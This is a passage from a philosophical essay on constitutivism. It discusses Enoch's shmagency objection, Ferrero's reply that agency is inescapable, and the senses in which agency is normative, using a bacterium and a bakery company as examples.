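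Pauer-Studer's solution distinguishes breaking a rule from rejecting it. A chess player who once moves a pawn sideways has made a mistake, but if she keeps doing it, her opponent will conclude that she has stopped playing. Similarly, someone can break a moral rule and still accept morality. This explains bad action well, but Pauer-Studer makes the categorical imperative constitutive of *moral* agency, not of agency as such. A person who rejects it altogether may lose her moral identity, but she can still act, so the rule no longer binds everyone who acts.

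Velleman has less trouble here, because an action can aim at making sense and still make very little, just as a belief aims at truth but may be false. But on his view, the wrong actions may count as failures. If the dieter sees herself as someone who always gives in at midnight, eating the ice cream may make more sense to her than leaving it in the freezer.

### Why be an agent?

Suppose one of these arguments works and every agent is under some standard. Enoch (2006), in *Agency, shmagency*, imagines a "shmagent" who doesn't care, a "nonagent who is very similar to agents" but lacks whatever aim is supposed to be constitutive of agency. If he is told that his movements don't count as actions, he can reply that he is happy to perform "shmactions" instead. The rules of chess bind only people who have a reason to play, and the rules don't supply that reason. Enoch concludes that the standards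 of agency likewise bind only those who have a reason to be agents, so constitutivism can't fully explain why anything binds us.

Ferrero replies that agency differs from chess in two ways. It has the widest jurisdiction, since playing chess or engaging in any similar activity is also a way of being an agent. It is also closed under reflection. A player can stop playing chess to consider whether it is worth playing, but considering whether agency is worthwhile is itself an exercise of agency. A shmagent who asks for reasons and weighs the answers is therefore already exercising the agency he says he doesn't care about.

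People can still stop being agents, for example by falling asleep or taking their own lives. But a person deciding whether to stop is still weighing reasons, and if she decides to, she has to remain an agent long enough to carry out her decision. Ferrero also allows that reflection may fail to vindicate agency, since someone could reason without error to the conclusion that she should give up reasoning.

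Enoch replies that being unable to avoid something is no more a reason to do it than already doing it is. A woman who can't stop playing chess, for example, may think about her moves and be unable to help trying to win. It still makes sense to ask whether she has any reason to care about winning, and the fact that she can't stop playing doesn't answer that question.

Ferrero's reply does defeat the shmagent as a partner in argument, but Enoch's question doesn't need a shmagent, because an ordinary agent can ask it about herself. A constitutivist could answer that a reason *is* whatever the standard of agency favours, so asking for a further reason to accept the standard makes no sense. But that answer would depend on a theory of what reasons are, not on the fact that we can't escape agency. *The Shmagency Question* (2015) similarly argues that philosophers on both sides are wrong about where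 the standard's authority comes from, and so overestimate Enoch's objection.

The reply from inescapability also covers very little, because the more a constitutivist builds into the standard for agency, the easier it is to reason without meeting it. For Ferrero, agency is the capacity to respond to reasons and to ask for and give them, and he doesn't try to derive any particular norms from it. Nobody can argue about agency without using that capacity, but one can easily argue about agency without treating reasons as public or caring whether one's life is unified.

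### Three things called normative

When people say that agency is normative, they may mean any of three things:

- A theorist recommends a standard, such as maximising expected utility.
- An interpreter has to assume that a system largely meets a standard in order to attribute beliefs and desires to it.
- The agent is itself under a standard, so that falling short is a failure on its part. McGann, in *Situated Agency*, uses this to separate actions, which can succeed or fail, from mere behaviour, such as that of the weather.

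A bacterium can conform to a recommendation, for example by tumbling at the rate that brings it the most sugar, but it can't follow one in Korsgaard's sense, which requires taking the principle as an instruction. Among interpreters, Davidson would attribute no beliefs to it because it has no language, while Dennett could use the intentional stance for whatever predictions it yields. The third kind of standard has the strongest case for applying to the bacterium, if norms can arise from self-maintenance, though the bacterium can't recognise its own failures or ask whether feeding is worthwhile. Korsgaard's standards don't apply to it, because it can't step back from its impulses and reflect on them.

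The company can meet all three. The bakery's owners can take advice about the second shop and act on it. The principle of charity also applies to the bakery, and gives it a reason to avoid the discursive dilemma, because nobody could work out what it believed if its official judgements contradicted one another on most questions.

Korsgaard's model is well suited to the standards that bind the company itself, because she explains the unity of a person by comparing it to that of a state. Canada demands that Iran give up its nuclear programme when its foreign minister does so, but not when a Canadian commentator does, because its constitution gives the minister that role. The bakery likewise has rules that distinguish a baker's complaint from a decision by the firm, and its owners can consider what the sales staff want before they commit the firm to anything.

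But a company differs from a person in a way that matters for Enoch's question, because its owners can consider it from outside. The bakery can deliberate about closing down only through its own procedures, as Ferrero would expect. Its owners can also discuss the matter over dinner as private individuals and ask what reason they have to keep the bakery going. They have the outside standpoint that Ferrero says no shmagent could occupy, so the bakery's standards bind them only if they have some reason to keep running it.
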